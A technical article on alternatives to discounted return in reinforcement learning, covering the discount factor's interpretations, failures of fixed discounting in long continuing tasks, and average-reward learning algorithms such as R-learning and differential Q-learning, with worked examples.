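# Alternatives to discounted return in reinforcement learning

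## Discounted return and what the discount factor does

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in numerical rewards. The rewards arrive one after another, so the designer has to decide how to combine them into a single number for the agent to maximise. The usual choice is to multiply each reward by the discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay, and add up the results. γ is a number from 0 to 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe this discounted sum as the most popular objective in the field, but a problematic one wherever the task itself contains no discounting. Their criticism depends on why the designer uses γ, and designers use it for quite different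 reasons.

### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

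For example, a factory machine can be either good or worn. A good machine earns more than a worn one, but each step of running it has a one-in-ten chance of wearing it out, and a worn machine stays worn until somebody pays for a repair.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 5 | good (probability 0.9) or worn (0.1) |
| worn | run | 3 | worn |
| worn | repair | −7 | good |

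A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The only real choice here is whether to repair the machine when it is worn, so the two policies that matter are always repairing it and running it worn forever. This is a continuing task, meaning it never ends, unlike an episodic task such as chess, where each game ends and a new one starts.

### Weighing rewards by delay

The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Write r₀ for the reward of the current action, r₁ for the next one, and so on. The discounted return is then

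G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent gets if it starts in that state and follows that policy. A value function gives this number for every state.

If every reward equals 1, the discounted return is 1/(1−γ). This number is also the agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it looks. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight on rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that carry all but a chosen share ε of the weight. For a fixed γ, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. The third column below sets ε at 1%.

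| γ | Effective horizon | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 46,050 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

At γ = 0.99, then, a reward 1,000 steps away must be some 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally.

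The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, and so looks about two seconds ahead. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses the example of an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions a second. Such a switch would need γ = 0.99999999 to look even one second ahead.

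For the machine, the choice of γ decides whether repair is worth its price. Repairing costs 10 now, because the operator pays 7 and gives up the 3 that a worn machine would have earned. In exchange the machine earns 2 extra on every step for which it stays good. It is certain to be good on the next step, and the chance that it still is falls by a factor of 0.9 with each step after that, so the discounted gain is

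2γ(1 + 0.9γ + (0.9γ)² + …) = 2γ/(1 − 0.9γ).

For the same machine, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this from about 9.5 to about 18.2 and changes the best policy from leaving the machine worn to repairing it. The break-even point is near γ = 0.91.

### Three readings of γ

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore wrote in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) that γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum".

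On the first reading, γ expresses a real preference for getting rewards sooner. A reward of 1 on the next step is worth γ now, as money would be at an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 1% at γ = 0.99. This preference is sensible if a step is a month or a year and the rewards are money, but it would be odd for a robot that acts ten times a second. A milder version appears in episodic tasks with a goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent with a single reward at the goal and no discounting has no reason to hurry, since it collects the same amount whenever it arrives. With discounting, arriving sooner is worth more. By Murphy's figures, at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

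On the second reading, the discounted return is exactly the expected undiscounted sum of rewards in a process that stops for good with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the state and whatever the agent does. The agent is sure of the first reward, and it collects the reward k steps later only if the process survives k chances to stop, which has probability γᵏ. The expected sum is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Van Roy obtains the same result by averaging over all possible lifespans. The mean lifespan is 1/(1−γ), which is also the effective horizon. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats discounting as a special case of a finite horizon and calls it a mistake to think of the horizon as infinite.

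If 1 − γ is interpreted as the chance of stopping at each step, γ can be calculated from facts about the task. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which implies a γ of about 0.999998, far above the values common in reinforcement learning. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this interpretation holds only if the chance of stopping is the same in every state and for every action. If a worn machine is more likely to break down permanently than one in good condition, no single γ describes the risk.

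Discounting can also serve purely as a mathematical trick. Over an unending future, the plain sum of rewards usually grows without limit, and when it does, it can't rank policies. Both ways of running the machine earn an infinite total, even though one earns more on average. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, every discounted sum is finite, so policies can be compared. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor artificial because it belongs to the solution method and describes nothing in the environment. *Economic Model Predictive Control* calls this justification unsatisfactory because it gives no insight into what γ means. It also gives no guidance on which γ to choose, and for the machine, 0.9 and 0.99 lead to opposite decisions.

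### The Bellman equation, and why repeated updates converge

Finite sums are only part of the attraction. Everything after the first term of the discounted return is γ times the return from the next step. Taking averages gives the Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning algorithms rest:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy takes in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum is over all possible next states. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the best possible policy, a is the action that makes the right-hand side largest. At γ = 0.9, the worn machine then has a value of 30 (since 30 = 3 + 0.9 × 30) and the good machine has a value of about 40.5. Repairing the worn machine would yield −7 + 0.9 × 40.5, or about 29.5, slightly less than leaving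 it alone.

One can find these values without solving equations by starting with a guess for every state, putting the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeating with the results as the new guesses. If every guess starts at zero, the guesses for the worn machine at γ = 0.9 are 0, 3, 5.7, 8.1 and so on. The gap to the true value starts at 30 and shrinks by a tenth each time, to 27, 24.3 and 21.9.

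This happens in every finite problem. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one update. For any given action, the reward is the same in both updates and cancels out, leaving γ times a difference between averages of the old guesses. Neither averaging nor picking the best action can increase the maximum difference. With γ below 1, the update is therefore what mathematicians call a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess. At γ = 1 the argument shows only that the difference doesn't grow, and the worn machine's guesses run 3, 6, 9, 12 without end. Dewanto and Gallagher list the contraction among the main reasons why discounted problems are easier to handle than problems that use the average reward per step. Looking further ahead takes more rounds, however. Guaranteeing a hundredfold cut in the error takes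 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

These updates require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent rarely has. Temporal-difference learning uses experience instead. After each step, the agent moves its estimate V(s) a small part of the way towards r + γV(s′), the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached. Suppose the agent values a good machine at 40 and a worn one at 30, runs the good machine, earns 5 and finds that the machine is now worn. With γ = 0.9, r + γV(s′) is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, and an agent that moves a tenth of the way lowers its estimate from 40 to 39.2.

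Function approximation is used when a problem has too many states for a table. The agent computes values from a formula with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, so that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. This can also do damage, because an update that improves one estimate may worsen others that later updates depend on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists assuming that convergence in tables transfers to neural networks as a common pitfall.

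### Objective and algorithm setting

The objective is the number used to rank two finished agents. An algorithm setting is anything the engineer can adjust to improve an agent's score on that number. Under the interest and stopping readings, γ is part of the objective, so changing it changes the task. Under the third reading, γ is a setting, and the engineer can pick whatever value works. The same paper often uses γ in both roles.

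Researchers commonly treat γ as a setting to tune. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) observes that researchers using the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of Atari games, train agents with γ below 1 but report the undiscounted score per episode. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) took undiscounted return as the goal and varied the γ used in the value estimates of PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy with the help of such learned estimates. Only γ = 1 is free of bias, which makes it the right choice in theory, but the best value in these experiments was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually hurt performance. Part of the explanation is that a sum reaching further into the future includes more random rewards, which makes it noisier. The paper also points to the difficulty of learning a good internal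 representation for long-range values.

A higher γ sometimes works better, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learns to tune a search algorithm while it runs. Raising γ above the default of 0.99 consistently improved results under two reward functions, especially on larger problems, but worsened them under a third, which shifted the rewards. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between looking far enough ahead and learning stably.

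Treating γ as a setting can lower performance in a way that better learning cannot fix. If the factory's owner cares about total earnings over many years, the right policy is to repair, but an agent that solves the problem perfectly at γ = 0.9 will still leave the machine worn. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this loss the metric gap, the difference in true performance between the best policy and the policy that is best under the discounted measure. Across several small tasks with a 12-step undiscounted objective, the gap depended strongly on γ, but not always in the same direction. Low values gave the smaller gap on one task, while an intermediate value was best on another, where no value closed the gap.

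An agent's choice depends as much on the form of its objective as on the value of a parameter such as γ. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a choice between three routes. The first gives a reward of 2 per step forever after a delay of two steps, the second gives 10 per step after five, and the third gives 11 per step after six. An agent that counts only its first five steps takes the first route. With γ = 0.9, the discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so a discounting agent takes the second. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward takes the third.

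The alternatives to discounted return change the objective, though many of them keep a discount factor in the algorithm. One family maximises the average reward per step, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Another gives the agent a goal to reach or a logical formula that its behaviour must satisfy. The third family learns the objective from people's comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

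## Where a fixed discount factor fails in long tasks

A fixed discount factor causes problems when an action's consequences arrive after the effective horizon. Raising γ lengthens the horizon but also makes learning harder.

### A choice between two loops

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a continuing task that has a single decision. From a central state, the agent can go left or right. Either way, it follows a five-step loop back to the centre, with no further choices. Going left gives a reward of 1 on the first step of the loop, and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth. In the long run, going right averages a reward of 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2.

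Both loops take equally long, so the choice depends only on the two rewards. The reward on the right arrives after a four-step delay, so a discounting agent compares 1 with 2γ⁴ and goes right only if γ is above about 0.841. At γ = 0.8 the delayed reward is worth 0.82, and an agent that perfectly optimizes its discounted return will go left forever, earning half of what it could.

Longer loops make this worse. With loops of L steps, the comparison is between 1 and 2γ^(L−1), so the break-even γ is 0.993 for 100-step loops and 0.9993 for 1,000-step loops. The common setting of 0.99 leads to the wrong choice once the loops have 70 steps or more. Any γ below 1 leads to the wrong choice if the loops are long enough.

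### The partial-order argument

Naik and colleagues argue that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks is not an optimisation problem. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a number that ranks them, but the standard definition of a discounted-optimal policy includes no such number. Under that definition, a policy is optimal if its value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. This gives only a partial order, because two policies can't be ranked if one has the higher value in some states and the other has the higher value in others.

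The gaps do no harm if the agent can store a separate action for every state, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best in every state. Function approximation limits the agent to the policies its formula can represent, and in a large problem these usually don't include the best policy. The agent has to settle for the best policy it can represent, but there may be no representable policy that is best in every state.

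For example, suppose a plant alternates between day and night, one step each. Setting A earns 20 by day and nothing at night, while setting B earns 19 at night and nothing by day. An agent that can't tell day from night has to use the same setting for both. At γ = 0.9 the values are as follows.

| Policy | Value starting by day | Value starting at night | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
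| always A | 105.3 | 94.7 | 10 |
| always B | 90.0 | 100.0 | 9.5 |

A is better from the day state and B from the night state. Choosing between the settings at random gives intermediate results in both columns, so no available policy is best in both states. An agent with a clock could avoid this problem by using A by day and B at night.

To rank the two policies, someone has to combine the values in each row into a single number, which means deciding how much each state counts. A natural weight for a state s is d(s), the share of its time that the agent spends there in the long run under the policy in question. The weighted value is then

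J = Σ d(s) V(s).

Replacing V(s) with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives

J = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ [Σ d(s) p(s′ | s)] V(s′),

where r(s) and p(s′ | s) are the reward and the transition probabilities under the policy. The first sum is the average reward per step, r̄. The inner sum in square brackets runs over s and gives the share of steps on which the agent arrives in s′. In the long run this equals d(s′), the share of time it spends there. The last term is therefore γJ, which leaves J = r̄ + γJ, or

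J = r̄/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so it can't change their order. In the plant, where each state has a weight of one half, A scores 100 and B scores 95. At γ = 0.5 they would score 20 and 19. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them therefore ranks policies by average reward, whatever the value of γ. Naik (2024) concludes in the lecture slides *Demystifying Discounting* that γ then plays no part in defining the problem.

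Ordinary discounted algorithms don't maximise average reward. Q-learning, one of the most widely used, estimates the discounted value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. In the task with two loops at γ = 0.8, the visit-weighted value is 1 for going left and 2 for going right. Q-learning still goes left, because it compares only the discounted rewards that follow from the central state and ignores how a change of policy affects the time the agent spends in each state. Dewanto and Gallagher show the same omission using the formula for how the average reward changes with a policy's parameters. One part of the formula uses discounted action values, and another accounts for changes in how often the agent visits each state. Learning algorithms usually drop the part about visits because it is hard to estimate.

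### Fixing the start state

The usual reply to Naik and colleagues is that the agent must start in some state. If the designer specifies the probability of each starting state, each policy's discounted value, averaged over those states, is a single number. Dewanto and Gallagher give this average as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in small steps to raise it. With this objective, discounted reinforcement learning is an optimisation problem, with or without function approximation, so the title of the 2019 paper is too strong if taken literally.

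Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the start-state objective gives too much importance to the early part of a task that never ends. The agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it meets later may look nothing like them. In the plant at γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at night would prefer setting B, because B gives its reward one step sooner. It would then earn 9.5 per step instead of 10 for as long as the plant runs. Choosing another fixed weighting of the states would not remove the objection, because somebody would have to supply the weights, and the agent would in effect be solving a task with the same dynamics but different starting states.

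The strength of this argument depends on what γ represents. If 1−γ is a real chance of stopping at each step, most of the steps the agent experiences come early, and the start-state objective is the right one. If the plant will run indefinitely, a one-step head start is a poor reason to accept lower earnings from then on. Naik seems right to make the narrower claim, in the 2024 lecture, that the standard discounted objective is not well defined for continuing tasks with function approximation. The lecture lists start-state weighting as one possible way to rank policies.

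### Trouble near γ = 1

A high enough γ solves this problem. Every finite problem has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which discounted-optimal policies also maximise the average reward. For the two loops it is 0.841. But the threshold depends on the task's dynamics, which the agent doesn't know in advance, so the safe choice is a γ very close to 1.

When γ is close to 1, the values become very large because they grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), while the differences between actions hardly grow. The table shows this for the central state of the two loops. The second column is the value of always going right, and the third is what the agent loses by going left once and then always going right.

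| γ | Value of the central state | Loss from one wrong turn | Loss as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 9.7% |
| 0.99 | 39.2 | 0.92 | 2.3% |
| 0.999 | 399.2 | 0.99 | 0.25% |

At γ = 0.999, an error of half a percent in one action's estimated value is enough to make a worse action look better, because most of each value is the constant r̄/(1−γ). This constant is the same in every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose an action. Reward centering removes it by subtracting the average reward, r̄, from every reward.

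Dewanto and Gallagher measured how the discount factor affects learning speed by running Q-learning with a range of values on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every other move, and its moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction. After each success the agent returns to the start, so the task never ends and average reward is the natural measure. The threshold was about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ settled on inferior policies and agents with a higher γ learned more slowly, so a γ near the threshold worked best.

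An effective horizon of six steps was enough on a grid 25 squares wide, which suggests that the size of a task is a poor guide to the γ it needs. In three other families of tasks, the threshold for γ moved when Dewanto and Gallagher changed the number of states or the size of a reward. Raising γ doesn't always help, because the loss from too low a γ can rise and fall several times before γ reaches the threshold.

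They also mapped the performance of policies with only two adjustable parameters on three small tasks. With γ far below the threshold, the parameters that maximised discounted value did not maximise average reward. The policy with the highest average reward was only a local maximum of discounted value, so an algorithm that found the global maximum would have missed it.

Tasks that end can have the same problem if their episodes are long. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove an upper bound on how much of an episode's undiscounted total reward an agent can lose by learning discounted values. Part of the bound shrinks to zero as the agent's estimates come to satisfy the discounted Bellman equation. The rest is proportional to 1−γ and to the length of the longest possible episode, and training doesn't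 reduce it. With a fixed γ, the bound therefore becomes too loose to rule out a large loss when episodes are long enough, though it doesn't show that such a loss occurs.

Yin and colleagues give a small example in which discounting causes an actual loss. An agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from one state to another. From there it can either finish, for another −1, or go back, for a reward of γ. Finishing has a discounted return of −1−γ, and moving back and forth forever has a discounted return of −1. The discounting agent therefore never finishes, although each round trip loses 1−γ and the undiscounted total falls without limit. They conclude that this happens however close γ is to 1, but that is true only because they set the reward for going back equal to γ, so the task changes with the discount factor. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the agent finishes once γ exceeds about 0.97.

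Yin and colleagues trained standard algorithms on a simulated moon lander and simulated walking robots. At γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of about 33 steps, episodes with the same discounted return often had very different total rewards, so the agent had trouble telling good episodes from mediocre ones. They adjusted the recorded rewards so that an episode with a higher total always had a higher discounted return. This improved results in all the experiments at γ = 0.97 and brought the lander to about the level it reached with γ = 0.99.

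On two walking tasks with episodes of up to 8,000 steps, learning from the adjusted rewards with γ = 0.99 did better by the end of training than ordinary learning with γ at either 0.99 or 0.999. In some runs at 0.999, the robots kept going for longer but still scored poorly. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the discounted returns, which easily exceeded 1,000 and were hard for the neural network to fit. That fits the arithmetic above, though the experiments don't separate the effect of large returns from that of the extra noise in a longer sum. Their method keeps γ in the algorithm and changes only what the discounted return measures.

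Some long tasks have no such conflict. If a deterministic task pays the same positive reward on every step, as in balancing a pole, Yin and colleagues prove that discounted and undiscounted return both rank longer episodes higher, as long as the value assigned to the end of the episode is below the reward divided by 1−γ. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100. One algorithm learned to balance the pole for the full 500 steps when the end was assigned a value of 0, but learned to drop it within ten steps when that value was 100.1.

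### What discounting provides in return

Discounted methods work whatever the structure of the task. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the simpler average-reward methods assume a policy earns the same long-run reward from every starting state. This assumption fails for a robot that can fall into either of two pits with different rewards and no way out. The contraction argument for discounted values still applies to this robot.

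Discounting also reduces noise. If every reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1, the discounted return has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. But discounting introduces bias, because the agent estimates a different quantity from the one it is meant to maximize. Dewanto and Gallagher note that shortening the runs or subtracting a baseline can also reduce variance.

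When data are scarce, planning with a low γ can produce a better policy even when the policy is judged by a higher γ. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate the transition probabilities from experience and then plan as if the estimates were correct. It compares γ with the number of adjustable parameters in a statistical model. Too many parameters lead to overfitting, and a high γ similarly gives the planner more ways to fit accidents of the data. With the rewards known and γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), the one that takes the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

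Their theorem puts the two effects side by side. Let γ* be the discount factor by which the designer judges the result, and γ the one used in planning. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss in value is at most

R(γ* − γ) / ((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term limits the loss from planning with γ below γ*, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second limits the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The formula is too loose to use for choosing γ. In the problem with ten states, at γ = γ* = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the agent must try each action in each state more than 100,000 times before the limit falls below the largest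 possible loss.

The predicted pattern appears in simulations. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, set γ* at 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best planning γ was well below 0.99 on average and rose with the amount of data. The average probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the experimenters broke ties between equally good values at random. The losses are better evidence. They were high at 0.99 when there were few runs, and high at a small γ when there were many. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on data held back from the planner, came close to the best fixed value throughout. The effects of an action probably fade quickly in random problems like these, though, and a low γ would do far more harm in a task built like the two loops.

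*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that planning with a lower γ leads to the same policy as keeping the original γ and assuming that the agent sometimes jumps to a random state. Planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 is equivalent to assuming a 9% chance of such a jump at every step. This assumption is sensible for an agent with an unreliable model of its environment, but it makes long plans look pointless even when they would work.

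Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar equivalence for temporal-difference learning. Lowering the discount factor from γ* to γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping γ* and adding a penalty of (γ* − γ)/(2γ) times the square of each estimated value, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. For example, going from 0.99 to 0.9 amounts to a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value. The penalty discourages large estimates, so a few spurious ones do less damage. It has little effect on states that the agent rarely visits, so a lower γ helped most when the data covered the states evenly. A lower γ also helped more when the agent was slow to move around the whole state space, because a short run then gives a less representative sample.

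Amit and colleagues trained policies on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored the final policies by undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with fewer. They also tried a standard alternative, penalising large parameters in the value estimate while leaving γ high. This worked about as well as lowering γ in small tabular problems. On the robots, it did better than lowering γ in some tasks and worse in others. Scarce data is therefore a reason to regularise, but an engineer can often do so without shortening the agent's horizon.

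## Maximising the average reward per step

The average-reward objective has no discount factor. It ranks policies by how much they earn per step in the long run. If a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its average reward is

r̄ = lim (1/n) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n → ∞,

where E stands for the expected value. An agent that always repairs the factory machine from the first section finds it good on 10 steps out of 11. It earns (10 × 5 − 7)/11, or about 3.91 per step, while an agent that leaves the machine worn earns 3. Repairing is therefore better, and nobody had to choose a γ to find that out.

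### Differential value

The average reward can't guide single actions, because no single step affects a long-run average. An agent that wastes a thousand steps and then behaves perfectly still has the best possible r̄. To choose actions it also needs the differential value of each state, which is how much more total reward the state yields than the average would predict:

h(s) = E[(r₀ − r̄) + (r₁ − r̄) + (r₂ − r̄) + …], starting from s.

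*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A, B and C. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other two moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. An agent that starts at A is 2 ahead of the average after one step, 1 ahead after two and level after three, and then the pattern repeats. This running total never settles, so for cyclic cases the formal definition takes its long-run average. For A, that is the average of 2, 1 and 0, which is 1. The running totals from B are −1, −2 and 0, which average −1, and those from C are −1, 1 and 0, which average 0.

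| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 99.00 | 100.00 |
| Discounted value at γ = 0.99, minus 100 | 1.01 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99 the discounted values are all close to 100, and subtracting 100 leaves almost exactly the differential values. The reason is that each reward equals r̄ plus a deviation from r̄. The discounted sum of the constant part is r̄/(1−γ), which is 100 here. The discounted sum of the deviations approaches the differential value as γ approaches 1. Blackwell proved the general result in 1962:

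V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s),

where the error e(s) vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first term outgrows the others as γ rises, which is why discounted-optimal policies maximise the average reward above the Blackwell discount factor. Among policies with the same average reward, the second term decides.

The expansion also shows that adding a constant c to every reward raises every discounted value by c/(1−γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99, but does not change the differential values.

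### The Bellman equation without γ

Differential values satisfy a Bellman equation of their own:

h(s) = r(s, a) − r̄ + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

The value of a state is the next reward minus the average reward, plus the expected value of the next state. For the loop, this gives h(A) = 3 − r̄ + h(B), h(B) = −r̄ + h(C) and h(C) = −r̄ + h(A). Adding the three equations cancels the values and leaves 3r̄ = 3, so the average reward is 1. The equations don't determine the values uniquely. They hold when h(A), h(B) and h(C) are 1, −1 and 0, but also when they are 101, 99 and 100, or any other numbers with the same differences.

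This freedom doesn't affect the agent's choice of actions, which depends only on differences between values. The true differential values can be recovered by requiring them to average to zero, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) does this with a second learner that treats the first learner's value estimates as rewards. The average of these rewards is the unwanted constant, which is then subtracted from the estimates.

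For the best policy, a is again the action that makes the right-hand side largest. If the owner always repairs the machine, a good machine is worth 10.91 more than a worn one. Repairing now instead of running the worn machine for another step reduces the immediate reward by 10 but adds 10.91 in value, so it is better by 0.91.

Without γ, the contraction argument from the first section no longer applies, because it relied on γ being below 1. Proving convergence requires a different argument and some assumptions about which states the agent can reach.

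### Three learning rules

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn a table of action values. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the differential value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between what it just experienced and what it had estimated:

δ = r − ρ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

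ρ is the agent's current estimate of the best achievable average reward, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The agent then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is a small step size. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same update, except that it multiplies the maximum by γ and omits ρ. The average-reward algorithms differ from one another mainly in how they obtain ρ.

*A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (Schwartz, 1993) introduced R-learning, which stores ρ as a separate number. When the agent takes the action it currently rates highest, R-learning moves ρ part of the way towards r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·). When the agent takes a different action to explore, R-learning leaves ρ unchanged, because Schwartz feared that exploratory actions would skew the average. R-learning did much better than Q-learning in some simple cases, but it had no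 convergence proof. *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, a section of the 1996 survey by Kaelbling and colleagues, notes that R-learning seemed to have convergence problems on some tasks.

*Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost* (Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar, 2001) gave the first rigorous convergence analysis. Its relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning stores only the table and calculates ρ from it. In the simplest version, ρ is the current value of a fixed reference entry. Other versions use the mean or the maximum of the whole table. This works because the Bellman equation determines the values only up to an additive constant. If ρ is too high, the errors are negative on balance and push the table's entries down, which lowers ρ too. The table converges to the one solution whose reference entry equals the best average reward.

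Differential Q-learning, which Wan and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper, stores ρ separately, as R-learning does. After every step, exploratory or not, it adds ηαδ to ρ, where η is a positive constant and δ is the same error used to update the table.

The table below shows three steps of differential Q-learning with the factory machine. Every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 1.

| Step | Error δ | Updated entry | New ρ |
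|---|---|---|---|
| Run the good machine, which wears out | 5 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 5 | Q(good, run) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run the worn machine | 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 2.5 | Q(worn, run) = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Repair it | −7 − 0.75 + 0.5 − 0 = −7.25 | Q(worn, repair) = −0.725 | 0.025 |

RVI Q-learning with Q(good, run) as its reference entry would make the same first two updates. On the third step its ρ would still be 0.5, so the error would be −7 and the new entry would be −0.7. R-learning would update its table on the third step but not its estimate of the average reward, because running had the higher estimated value and repairing was an exploratory action.

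Three steps are too few for the agent to learn to repair the worn machine, and it still prefers to run it. With enough experience and suitably shrinking step sizes, differential Q-learning would reach ρ = 3.91, with values of 8.88 for running the good machine, −2.94 for running the worn one and −2.03 for repairing it. The corresponding values under RVI Q-learning would all be 4.97 lower, at 3.91, −7.91 and −7.00. Both methods would therefore favour repair by 0.91.

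In every row of the worked example, ρ equals the sum of the table's entries, because each error changes both by the same amount. In general, ρ equals η times that sum, plus a constant set by the starting values. Wan and colleagues base their convergence proof on this relationship. Differential Q-learning is therefore a kind of RVI Q-learning that uses the scaled sum in place of a reference entry, applied to a problem whose rewards are all shifted by the same constant. The 2001 proof didn't cover the scaled sum in general, so Wan and colleagues extended it.

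The two algorithms differ in practice on a queueing task with ten servers. Customers arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent decides whether to give each one a free server or turn the customer away. Serving a customer earns a reward equal to the customer's priority. Wan and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times for 80,000 steps. The average reward typically rose from about 2.2, what an agent earns by accepting everyone, to about 2.6, close to the optimum of 2.7.

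Differential Q-learning learned at about the same speed across a wide range of η. The speed of RVI Q-learning depended heavily on which of the 88 possible reference entries the experimenters chose. Entries for common situations, such as two free servers and a high-priority customer, worked well, while entries for rare ones, such as ten free servers, worked badly. To choose well, an engineer would have to know which situations are common under a good policy, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

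Reference entries are even more awkward with function approximation. Naik points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (2024) that an agent without access to the underlying states can't compute the mean or maximum over all of them. Storing ρ separately avoids this problem, but the convergence proofs for both algorithms cover only the tabular case.

### Learning from another policy's data

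Averaging the rewards received gives a correct estimate of the average reward only for the policy that produced the data. Suppose an agent repairs a worn machine on only one step in ten. Under this policy, the machine is good half the time and rewards average 3.5. If the agent always repaired a worn machine, the average would be 3.91.

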